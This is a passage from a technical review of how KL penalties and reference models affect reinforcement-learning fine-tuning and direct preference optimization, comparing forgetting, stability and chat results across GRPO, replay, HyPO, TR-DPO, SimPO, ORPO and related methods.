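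In that exception, Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.4 points on its other tasks after learning to follow instructions, even with the penalty. For the other five pairings of a larger model (Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B) with a task, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.5, so there was much less forgetting to prevent. If a model forgets almost nothing without a penalty, adding one can't reduce forgetting by much. The null results therefore show that these runs didn't need a penalty, but not that a penalty is useless when forgetting is serious.

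Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on a longer sequence of seven question-answering tasks. After SFT, accuracy averaged 54.0% across the tasks and had fallen by an average of 10.4 points from each task's best score. After GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.01), accuracy averaged 60.0% and the average fall was 2.3 points. Without the penalty, GRPO averaged 59.5%.

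On that measure, the penalty made almost no difference. But without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart several times from an earlier checkpoint before it converged. The 59.5% therefore comes only from the successful attempts. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly helps stabilize optimization.

Their tests of general ability give less support for removing the penalty. They ran each test with two kinds of prompt, one that asked the model to reason before answering and one that asked for the answer directly.

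| Benchmark | Prompt | Before training | GRPO with KL | GRPO without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (academic questions with images) | reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU | direct | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | direct | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE (is a named object in the image?) | reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE | direct | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

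On POPE, the unpenalized model's score fell 12.4 points when it reasoned before answering, whereas the penalized model's score rose. But the unpenalized model did better than the penalized one when answering directly. It could evidently still recognize objects, so the damage was probably in its written reasoning, where Lai and colleagues noticed hallucination. The reward covered only the final answer and the format, so nothing in it kept the reasoning faithful to the image. Here the penalty seems to have protected that faithfulness while making almost no difference to what the model learned.

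The penalty alone can't explain why GRPO retained so much, because the model lost capability under ReMax with the same penalty (β = 0.01). ReMax compares each response with the model's single most predictable one, instead of with a group of responses as GRPO does. After ReMax training, the model's average accuracy was 53.9%, and its MMLU-Pro score with reasoning had fallen from 47.5% to 35.4%.

Luo and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the penalty in their own sequence of image-and-text tasks, where scores fell by about 11 points for GRPO models trained without it and 6.5 for those trained with it. This fits the pattern in Chen and colleagues' results, where the penalty mattered more when models trained without it forgot more. The two sequences used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

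### Faster learning, then decline

Hong and colleagues found a sharper trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 20,000 problems, most with images, and tested it on two visual mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with KL | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without KL | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL relaxed on hard problems | 66.1 | 40.1 |

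Without the penalty, the model improved quickly on MathVista, then began to decline. The penalized model improved slowly but steadily and scored higher on general image-and-text benchmarks. Hong and colleagues attribute the unpenalized model's decline and lower general scores to forgetting.

The general scores don't show whether the penalty protects existing capabilities or only resists the change being trained. The penalized model gained 2.7 points on MathVista and the unpenalized one gained 6.3, so the penalized model may have kept more of its general abilities because it had learned less. A fairer comparison would stop the unpenalized run when it had gained 2.7 points and test its general abilities then. For a developer who cares only about visual mathematics, the unpenalized run's early peak was better than any result with the ordinary penalty.

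In the run shown in the table's last row, Hong and colleagues reduced β for right answers, most of all on problems that the model usually got wrong. If seven of eight responses were wrong, the remaining right one received about 29% of the normal penalty. If only one was wrong, the right ones received about 91%. Wrong answers kept the full penalty. This model beat both the ordinary penalized model and the unpenalized one, which suggests that much of the ordinary penalty's harm to performance came from resisting the reinforcement of rare right answers. It also suggests that some penalty was better than none, at least for this model.

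### Does training on the model's own responses make the penalty unnecessary?

One explanation for the null results is that reinforcement learning already stays close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* supports this, because its main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty and still moved less from the starting model than SFT did. The small divergences that Chen and colleagues measured for GRPO are weaker support, because those runs included a KL penalty (β = 0.05).

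Chen and colleagues use a simple model to show how training on a model's own responses might protect old knowledge. They represent the ideal policy as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The old-knowledge hump holds 75% of the probability. The curve for the model in training also has two humps, but the one for the new task starts in the wrong place. They compare two ways of moving it.

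- Training on samples from the correct location resembles SFT. By the time the model had learned the new task well, its overlap with the old hump had fallen by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Training on the model's own samples resembles reinforcement learning. The second hump slid into place and left the old one largely intact.

The result depends on the starting model. When that model had only one hump, training on its own samples did slightly more damage than the SFT-like method, with a loss of 0.70 compared with 0.64. When the second hump started further from its target, the reinforcement-learning version also began to forget. So on-policy training may protect old knowledge only when the starting model already does something close to what the new task requires.

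The two-hump model illustrates how training can move probability around, but it also leaves out a major cause of forgetting. A language model's tasks share parameters, so learning chemistry might damage the parameters it needs for code. In the two-hump model, each hump has its own center and width, so moving one doesn't distort the other.

Experiments on real models give better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on their own correct answers. Forgetting was severe when all the answers came from the starting model, but mild or absent when the models generated new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts). Models trained the second way also matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task. This method had no reference-model penalty, so the model's own fresh responses were enough to prevent most of the damage.

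Longer training might still reveal a need for the penalty. Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs, or roughly 200 to 300 updates if their batch sizes count prompts. A short ablation could miss problems that appear later in training. Lai and colleagues saw instability only in the last three of seven tasks, and Hong and colleagues saw the decline only after an initial rise.

### Estimating the penalty can change what it does

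A null result could also occur because the penalty was not working as intended. Training code estimates the KL divergence from samples, and the choice of estimator can change the penalty's effect. One plausible choice removes that effect altogether.

Let ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response y that the trained model has just produced. Three common estimators are

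k₁ = ln ρ,  k₂ = ½(ln ρ)²,  k₃ = 1/ρ − 1 + ln ρ.

The average of k₁ over the trained model's responses equals the reverse KL. The average of k₃ does too if the trained model gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, because the average of 1/ρ is then 1. Developers often prefer k₃ because it is less noisy when the two models are similar.

Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. The gradient of the reverse KL is the average of ln ρ · ∇ln π(y), where ∇ln π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. Subtracting β · k₁ from the reward, as PPO usually does, produces this gradient. GRPO instead adds k₃ to the loss and differentiates it while holding the sampled responses fixed. Liu and colleagues compare the methods by the number each multiplies ∇ln π(y) by. A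 larger positive multiplier lowers the response's probability more, and a negative one raises it.

| Method | Multiplier | Response 148 times likelier than under the reference | Response 148 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward, or k₂ in the loss | ln ρ | 5 | −5 |
| k₁ in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k₃ in the loss (GRPO) | 1 − 1/ρ | 0.99 | −147 |

With k₁ in the loss, the penalty's gradient gives every response the same weight, whatever probability the reference model assigns it. Because probabilities must sum to 1, these gradients cancel on average and the penalty only adds noise. The training log would still show a correct estimate of the KL divergence. Anyone who removed the penalty would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that reference models don't matter.

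GRPO's version does have an effect, but not quite the one in its formula. Liu and colleagues describe it as a first-order approximation to the reverse-KL gradient, which is accurate when the two models are close. For larger differences, a line of algebra identifies what it does on average:

E[ (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇ln π ] = −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇ln π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is the gradient of the forward KL. More precisely, because GRPO applies the estimator to each token, it follows the forward KL of the next-token probabilities at the positions that the trained model's own responses reach. GRPO's penalty should therefore protect the reference model's common answers and hinder the discovery of unusual solutions less than the reverse-KL formula suggests.

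Sampling makes that protection erratic. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, and training has reduced B to 0.001. Only about one sample in a thousand will be B, with a multiplier of 1 − 0.1/0.001 = −99. Almost all of the pull back toward the reference model comes from those rare samples. In most groups of eight responses, B does not appear and the penalty does nearly nothing. When B does appear, the update may be very large. Liu and colleagues warn that the penalty only weakly restrains responses that have become much more likely and is unstable on those that have become much less likely.

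The same multipliers suggest why a typical β restrains GRPO so little. A right answer in a group with seven wrong ones has an advantage of about 2.65. If training has already made one of its tokens far more likely than it was under the reference model, the k₃ penalty pushes back with a strength of at most β, or 0.01 in Lai and colleagues' setting. That is less than half a percent of the push from the reward. When all eight responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the penalty provides the only gradient. The penalty therefore acts mainly on prompts that the model has either mastered or can't yet solve, unless the training code discards those groups.

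Another bias arises when developers make several updates from one batch of responses, because after the first update the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. The usual correction for this applies to a penalty inside PPO's reward, but Liu and colleagues note that implementations generally omit it when the penalty is in the loss. Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after sampling, so this bias should not affect their comparison.

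These problems can't account for all the results. Removing the penalty made training unstable for Lai and colleagues and faster for Hong and colleagues, so the penalty had an effect in both cases. A weak effective penalty could more easily explain the null results of Chen and colleagues, but the exception for Llama suggests that their penalty had some effect too. Because the estimators differ, two ablations at the same β may still have removed quite different penalties. The distinction between an estimator's value and its gradient is also still easy to miss. For example, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), a study of removing knowledge from models, uses k₃ with GRPO and calls it unbiased, but k₃ is unbiased only as an estimate of the value of reverse KL, not of its gradient.

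### Forgetting within a single task

In the experiments so far, forgetting mostly means damage to other tasks. Shen and colleagues studied how a model loses solutions to the task it is being trained on, even though the set of training prompts never changes. They call this endogenous forgetting because the model's own changes cause it.

It happens because the model generates its own training data. As it improves, its responses to some prompts become all right or all wrong, so those prompts no longer provide a reward signal. The solutions it samples for other prompts change too. If an update for one problem makes the solution to another too rare to sample, GRPO can't reinforce that solution and the model may never recover it.

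Average accuracy hides these losses, so Shen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into two parts. They track the model's chance of solving each test problem across checkpoints.

- *Attained gain* is the rise from the starting chance to the best one reached so far.
- *Unrecovered loss* is the fall from that best chance to the current one.

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time at the start of training, 70% at its best and 50% at the end. Its attained gain is 50 points, its unrecovered loss is 20 and its net improvement is 30. Averaged over a test set, the net improvement still equals the gain minus the loss. In one unpenalized run, Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 23.7% to 34.4% in mathematics, a net improvement of 10.7 points that came from an attained gain of 28.2 minus an unrecovered loss of 17.5.

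Random variation can exaggerate both parts, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. To correct for this, Shen and colleagues split the responses at each checkpoint in half, using one half to choose the best checkpoint and the other to measure it. They still found substantial losses on the mathematics training problems, even though this correction tends to understate forgetting.

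To test whether the changing stream of data causes forgetting, researchers collected successful responses from GRPO runs for six combinations of model and task. They then used SFT to train new copies of each starting model on these responses, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order produced more attained gain and more unrecovered loss in all six cases, and lower final accuracy in four. For Llama-3.2-3B on programming, the original order resulted in 12.4 points of unrecovered loss and 53.2% final accuracy, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% when shuffled.

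Both copies trained on the same responses with the same settings, so the order must be responsible for the difference between them. The experiment isolates one cause of forgetting in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much that cause contributes in a real run.

### Replay compared with the penalty

Developers can store a model's successful responses and train on them again, even though they can't shuffle responses the model hasn't produced yet. Shen and colleagues added this kind of replay to GRPO, favoring prompts the model had recently struggled with. They measured single-attempt accuracy and coverage, which is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. None of the runs in this table, standard or replay, had a KL penalty.

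| Model and task | Accuracy: before | Standard | Replay | Coverage: before | Standard | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, programming | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter-for-digit puzzles | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

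In the first three rows, unpenalized training raised accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems even occasionally. Replay prevented most of that loss. On the puzzles, standard training stalled within about 150 steps because the model stopped producing right answers to prompts it had once solved and the reward signal disappeared. Replay kept those solutions available, and the model continued to learn.

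Shen and colleagues also tested a reverse-KL penalty toward the starting model, at β = 0.001 and 0.01. In mathematics, both strengths reduced the gain and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. In programming, the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited the gain.

In mathematics, standard training collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and adding the penalty did not consistently prevent this. Replay remained stable at both rates. A penalized model at the lower rate learned less and forgot more than a replay model at the higher one. Judging by Lai and colleagues' experience, a penalty can steady training, but it evidently can't be relied on when updates are large.

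Compared with no penalty, the KL term reduced both the attained gain and the unrecovered loss, as we would expect if it mainly resists change. Replay usually reduced the attained gain a little too, but it reduced the loss by more, so final accuracy was usually higher.

A penalty toward a fixed reference model is poorly suited to preventing a model from forgetting solutions it learned during training. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, standard training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 6.5% to 93.4%. A penalty toward the starting model would pull it back toward a policy that was usually wrong. If the model later forgot one of its new solutions, it might move closer to the reference, which would lower the penalty.

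Replay trains the model on stored successes, which is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from the distribution of those successes to the model. It therefore resembles an output-space penalty, but its target is more useful because it contains only verified solutions and grows during training. The comparison slightly favors replay, which adds training on stored responses at every step. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The tests covered only the kinds of task being trained, so a penalty that did poorly might still protect unrelated skills, such as translation.

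### Resetting the reference

ProRL periodically replaces the outdated reference with the current model and resets the optimizer, clearing its running record of recent gradients. Liu and colleagues say this solved the performance problem that had led others to drop the penalty, and they take ProRL as evidence that a KL term still helps prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable. ProRL's loss also uses k₂, which gives the correct reverse-KL gradient when the responses come from the current policy.

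In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the formula for the best penalized policy gives only about 2% accuracy for a model that starts with one right answer in a million. If the reference is then reset to that improved model, a second round ends at 99.8%. With resets, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it can move overall. This fits the RLHF experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, in which a 1-billion-parameter model achieved results with resets that it did not achieve with any fixed reference.

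Each reset also gives new skills some protection, because they become part of the reference, but it leaves the original skills less protected. If a model's translation gets worse during the first round, the worsened model becomes the new reference, and the penalty then discourages recovery as much as further decline.

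## What does the reference model do in direct preference optimization?

Setting β to zero in reinforcement learning removes the reference model and lets training continue, but in direct preference optimization (DPO) it stops all learning, because the reference model is part of the loss. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of response pairs in which a human or AI judge preferred one response to the other. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same KL-regularized objective that RLHF uses, but the reference model has a narrower role in DPO.

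### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the formula for the best penalized policy, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z.

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels ln Z, which nobody can compute. Write Δ_θ for the trained model's margin, ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l), and Δ_ref for the reference model's margin on the same pair. DPO minimizes the negative log-probability of the judge's choice:

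loss = −ln σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ).

Its gradient is

∇loss = −β · σ( −β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ) · ∇Δ_θ.

The last factor, ∇Δ_θ, is the direction in parameter space that widens the margin, and it does not depend on the reference model. The reference affects only the weight in the middle. That weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the two margins are equal. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.27 after the margin has widened by 10 nats and to 0.05 after 30 nats. So for a single pair, the reference model determines how quickly the push fades but not its direction, much like early stopping applied to each pair separately. This fading matters in practice, since the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight.

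If 90% of judges prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the trained model's margin exceeds the reference's by ln 9 / β, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. But most datasets record only one verdict per pair, and the loss is computed as if every judge would agree with it. No finite margin then minimizes the loss, so the gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant, avoids this because its loss is lowest when the trained model's margin exceeds the reference's by a fixed 1/(2β) nats, or 5 nats at β = 0.1.

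The derivation would recover the RLHF optimum exactly if the data covered comparisons among all possible responses. A real dataset usually has two responses per prompt, and the loss takes no account of the others. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.3 each, leaving 0.4 for everything else. With β = 0.1, these three trained models have the same DPO loss:

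| Model | Preferred | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Preferred response gains | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.589 | 0.22 |
| Both responses lose | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.589 | 0.59 |
| Both nearly vanish | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.589 | 0.91 |

An explicit KL penalty would favor the first of the three, because the penalty is averaged over the responses the model currently produces. DPO never samples those responses, so it doesn't directly penalize moving probability to them.

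### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

The reference model can hinder the intended change when it gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Suppose β = 0.1, the reference model's margin Δ_ref is −20, and training has raised the trained model's margin to −5. The trained model still makes the rejected response e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the preferred one. But because its margin is 15 nats better than the reference model's, the pair's gradient weight has fallen to σ(−1.5), or 0.18. Without the reference model, the weight would be σ(0.5), or 0.62. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this early drop in weight premature satisfaction.

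Some of this resistance follows from the KL-regularized objective itself. If 75% of judges prefer the first response, the optimal margin under the penalty is −20 + ln 3 / 0.1, or about −9, so even a perfect optimizer would leave the rejected response more likely. The optimum reverses the reference model's ranking only when more than 88% of judges prefer the first response. This is the conflict described earlier between a better answer and a more familiar one, but here human preferences replace the reward function.

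Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model that had already gone through preference training wrongly ranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 preference pairs. Length probably accounts for some of these errors. They used the log-probability of the whole response, which falls with every added token, so a long preferred response can have a lower probability than a short rejected one.

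Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). This keeps the ordinary DPO loss for pairs that the reference ranks correctly and weights the others as if there were no reference. In the example above, that restores the weight to 0.62.

The researchers trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model with each loss, using identical settings. The model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 55.9% of held-out pairs after training with DPO and 60.4% after training with HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's chat responses with its own, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO. These runs used β = 0.01, at which the example pair would get nearly the same weight from either loss (0.46 or 0.51). The benefit must therefore have come mostly from pairs with much larger margins, which are plausible for responses hundreds of tokens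 long, or from small differences that accumulated over many pairs.

The full version of HyPO also uses a reference model that has already had preference training, and it requires an extra 10 nats of margin. Yuan and colleagues tested this version on existing skills as well as chat. The table compares it with DPO and with SimPO, which has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

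| Starting model | Chat win rate: DPO | SimPO | HyPO | GSM8K: before | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

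Yuan and colleagues conclude that HyPO improves chat without significantly reducing core capabilities. Its average over six benchmarks rose in every case, helped by large gains on tests of truthfulness and science questions, but its mathematics score fell below the starting model's in all four, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. For both Llama models, the methods with better chat scores had worse mathematics scores. We would expect this pattern if DPO's reference model were mainly limiting change, although the Mistral results don't follow it. Because the full version of HyPO changes three things at once, we can't attribute the losses to the clipping alone.

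Resistance also helps when the judge was wrong and the reference model was right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the judge's errors in such cases. But ordinary DPO offers only limited protection, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whichever response is more likely under the reference model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) studied training on a model's own synthetic pairs, where many of the rejected responses were correct. When such pairs dominated the data, neither DPO nor two other reference-based methods beat the baseline.

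### When both responses become less likely

During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall, with the rejected one falling faster, as in the third and fourth rows of the earlier loss table. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It may be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but the paper found that it can move to responses with the opposite meaning.

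A language model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, roughly disagreement and emphasis, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 3) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −2). Adding this difference once to the text's vector changes the score of "No" by −2 − 2 = −4, of "Never" by −3 − 6 = −9, and of "Yes" by 2 − 2 = 0.

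If the model began with probabilities of 0.90 for "No" and 0.05 each for "Yes" and "Never", it now has 0.25 for "No" and 0.75 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 5 nats, so the DPO loss has fallen. At β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.38, so training continues in the same direction. The reverse KL from the reference is 1.7 nats, but the DPO loss does not measure it.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used DPO to train each model on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected responses were single words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39,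 while the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose. These figures are averages over ten prompts.

They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled refusals as better than compliance. Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Even with the reference model in place throughout, DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

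The theory in the paper explains why the reference did not help. It covers a whole family of losses, including DPO, in which the reference model affects only how strongly training widens each margin. What determines displacement is the similarity of the two responses inside the model. Razin and colleagues measure this by adding up the model's hidden vectors along each response, giving S₊ for the preferred response and S₋ for the rejected one, and computing

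S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊.

On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with high scores made the preferred responses much less likely, whereas training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. For the refusal task, a length-adjusted version of the score identified pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers as the main problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals, as did adding an SFT term that directly raises the preferred response's probability. Filtering increased refusals more than adding the SFT term did.

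Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many cases. It seems most dangerous when the two responses in a training pair are very similar and a response outside the pair is much worse than both.

### Changing the strength or choice of reference

Lowering β is the obvious way to reduce resistance. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the percentage of held-out pairs for which the model gave the preferred response a higher probability.

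| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | degenerate | 68.0 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting at the time, both models still misranked more than half the pairs after training. Reducing the reference model's influence let them correct more rankings, and up to a point it also improved their chat responses. Beyond that point, the rankings kept improving while the responses got worse, so HyPO's higher agreement rate may not mean better behavior.

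With a small β, the model's probabilities for a few tokens differed greatly from the reference model's. The token that ends a response lost the most probability on average, and responses became longer. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a constraint on the whole sequence does not effectively prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

They also replaced the reference with a stronger model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model's best win rate rose from 16.3% to 20.3%, but the Tulu 2 model did worse than before DPO. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Tulu 2 improved slightly, from 10.5% to 11.2%, and Mistral fell from 16.3% to 15.4%. They suggest that the reference must be similar enough to the model in training to help. Because a stronger reference is not an earlier copy of that model, there is little reason to expect it to preserve the model's own skills. The evidence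 here, as for the choice of β, consists only of chat win rates.

### Moving the reference

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced TR-DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but updates the reference model during training. The hard version copies the current model into the reference at fixed intervals. The soft version replaces the reference's parameters after every step with a weighted average of the current model's parameters (weight α) and the old reference's (weight 1 − α).

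A hard update resets the weight on every pair to 0.5. In the example with Δ_ref = −20 and Δ_θ = −5, this raises the weight from 0.18 to 0.5 and lets the model continue correcting its mistake. Unlike HyPO, it also renews the training pressure on pairs the model has already learned.

In the soft version with α = 0.8, the value Gorbatovski and colleagues used for Llama 3, the original parameters make up less than 1% of the reference after three steps of a run of about 480. The reference then follows closely behind the current model and does little to keep it near its starting point. Updating still faster, with α = 0.9 or a hard update more often than every 16 steps, made training unstable. This fits the finding of Rafailov and colleagues that models can degenerate when nothing makes the push fade.

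For the base version of Llama-3-8B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. Yuan and colleagues later found a rise from 24.3% to 31.8% for the same model, and gains of 1.4 to 5.8 points for three others. The two papers' DPO baselines differ by 6 points despite using the same starting model and data, so small differences between papers are weak evidence.

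Gorbatovski and colleagues also checked whether TR-DPO merely allows more change. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a dialogue task using both methods with several values of β, and had GPT-4 rate the responses. TR-DPO and DPO did about equally well at small distances from the original model. At larger distances, DPO's quality declined earlier, as in the overoptimization seen in RLHF, while TR-DPO reached a higher peak. At one matched distance, TR-DPO gave both the preferred and rejected responses higher probabilities than DPO did, so less probability had moved to other text.

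They reproduced that movement in a very small network that could generate nine sequences. After supervised training on three of them, they applied DPO to a single pair. Some of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair, even though the loss still included the fixed reference. With a moving reference, those sequences lost probability instead. These results, averaged over 100 runs, suggest that a fixed reference is not necessary to prevent displacement and may sometimes contribute to it.

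Results on older skills were mixed. Ordinary DPO slightly lowered the base model's scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of academic knowledge, and TR-DPO did modestly better than ordinary DPO. Most methods slightly lowered scores on graduate-level science questions and common sense, and raised them on reading comprehension. So moving the reference away from the original model did not generally cause more forgetting than keeping it fixed, at least over one pass through the data.

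### Removing the reference

Removing Δ_ref from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every response the same probability. Liu, Liu and Cohan show that the corresponding reinforcement learning objective rewards varied responses but does not penalize moving away from the original model. With the best β for each loss, Mistral trained without Δ_ref had a win rate of 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and its responses were twice as long. However, it ranked 69.7% of the preference pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO.

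Successful reference-free methods add some other restraint. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so short responses don't automatically score higher. ORPO combines an ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response with a term that raises that response's odds relative to the rejected one. SimPO beat DPO on chat in all four rows of the HyPO comparison. ORPO's result is less clear. An earlier comparison that used β = 0.1 ranked it above DPO, but Liu, Liu and Cohan found that DPO with a well-chosen β scored higher, 16.3% to 14.7%.

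*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods more broadly, on six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives the averages.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base with SFT | 25.4 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, base with SFT | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
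| Mistral-7B, instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

DPO lost the least on the instruct models, which had more existing capability to lose. But ORPO's larger losses on these models come from one benchmark, the instruction-following test IFEval. ORPO lowered Mistral's IFEval score from 48.4 to 37.6, while DPO raised it to 49.0. Averaged over the other five benchmarks, ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO for both instruct models. The reference model may have helped DPO preserve precise instruction following, but ORPO removes the reference model and also changes the rest of the loss, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference.

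Reference-free methods can also perform very differently from one another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each, and tested them on GSM8K. SimPO scored 38.2% and DPO 49.8%, the only statistically significant difference between DPO and any variant. ORPO scored 53.9%, but its advantage over DPO was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. SimPO and ORPO both drop the reference model, yet they had the worst and best of these scores, so what replaces the reference model seems to matter more than its removal. SimPO's low score is consistent with the large divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measured for it on chemistry questions.

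### Adding a chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared version of DPO, called χPO, keeps the reference and makes it resist large increases in probability more strongly. Huang and colleagues changed one line of the loss to do this. Let ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y). Under a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, the derivation gives

r(y) = β · ( ρ + ln ρ ) + a constant,

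instead of DPO's β · ln ρ plus a constant. Suppose 90% of judges prefer one response and β = 0.1. DPO's loss reaches its minimum only when the odds between the two responses have shifted by 22 nats, a factor of about 3.6 billion. Under χPO, making the preferred response 20 times as likely is enough, if the rejected response stays where it was.

The extra term has much less effect when probabilities fall. If both responses have become a hundred times less likely, ρ is 0.01 for each and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. The term therefore limits large increases in the probability of preferred responses that were unlikely under the reference model, but it does not directly prevent the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe.

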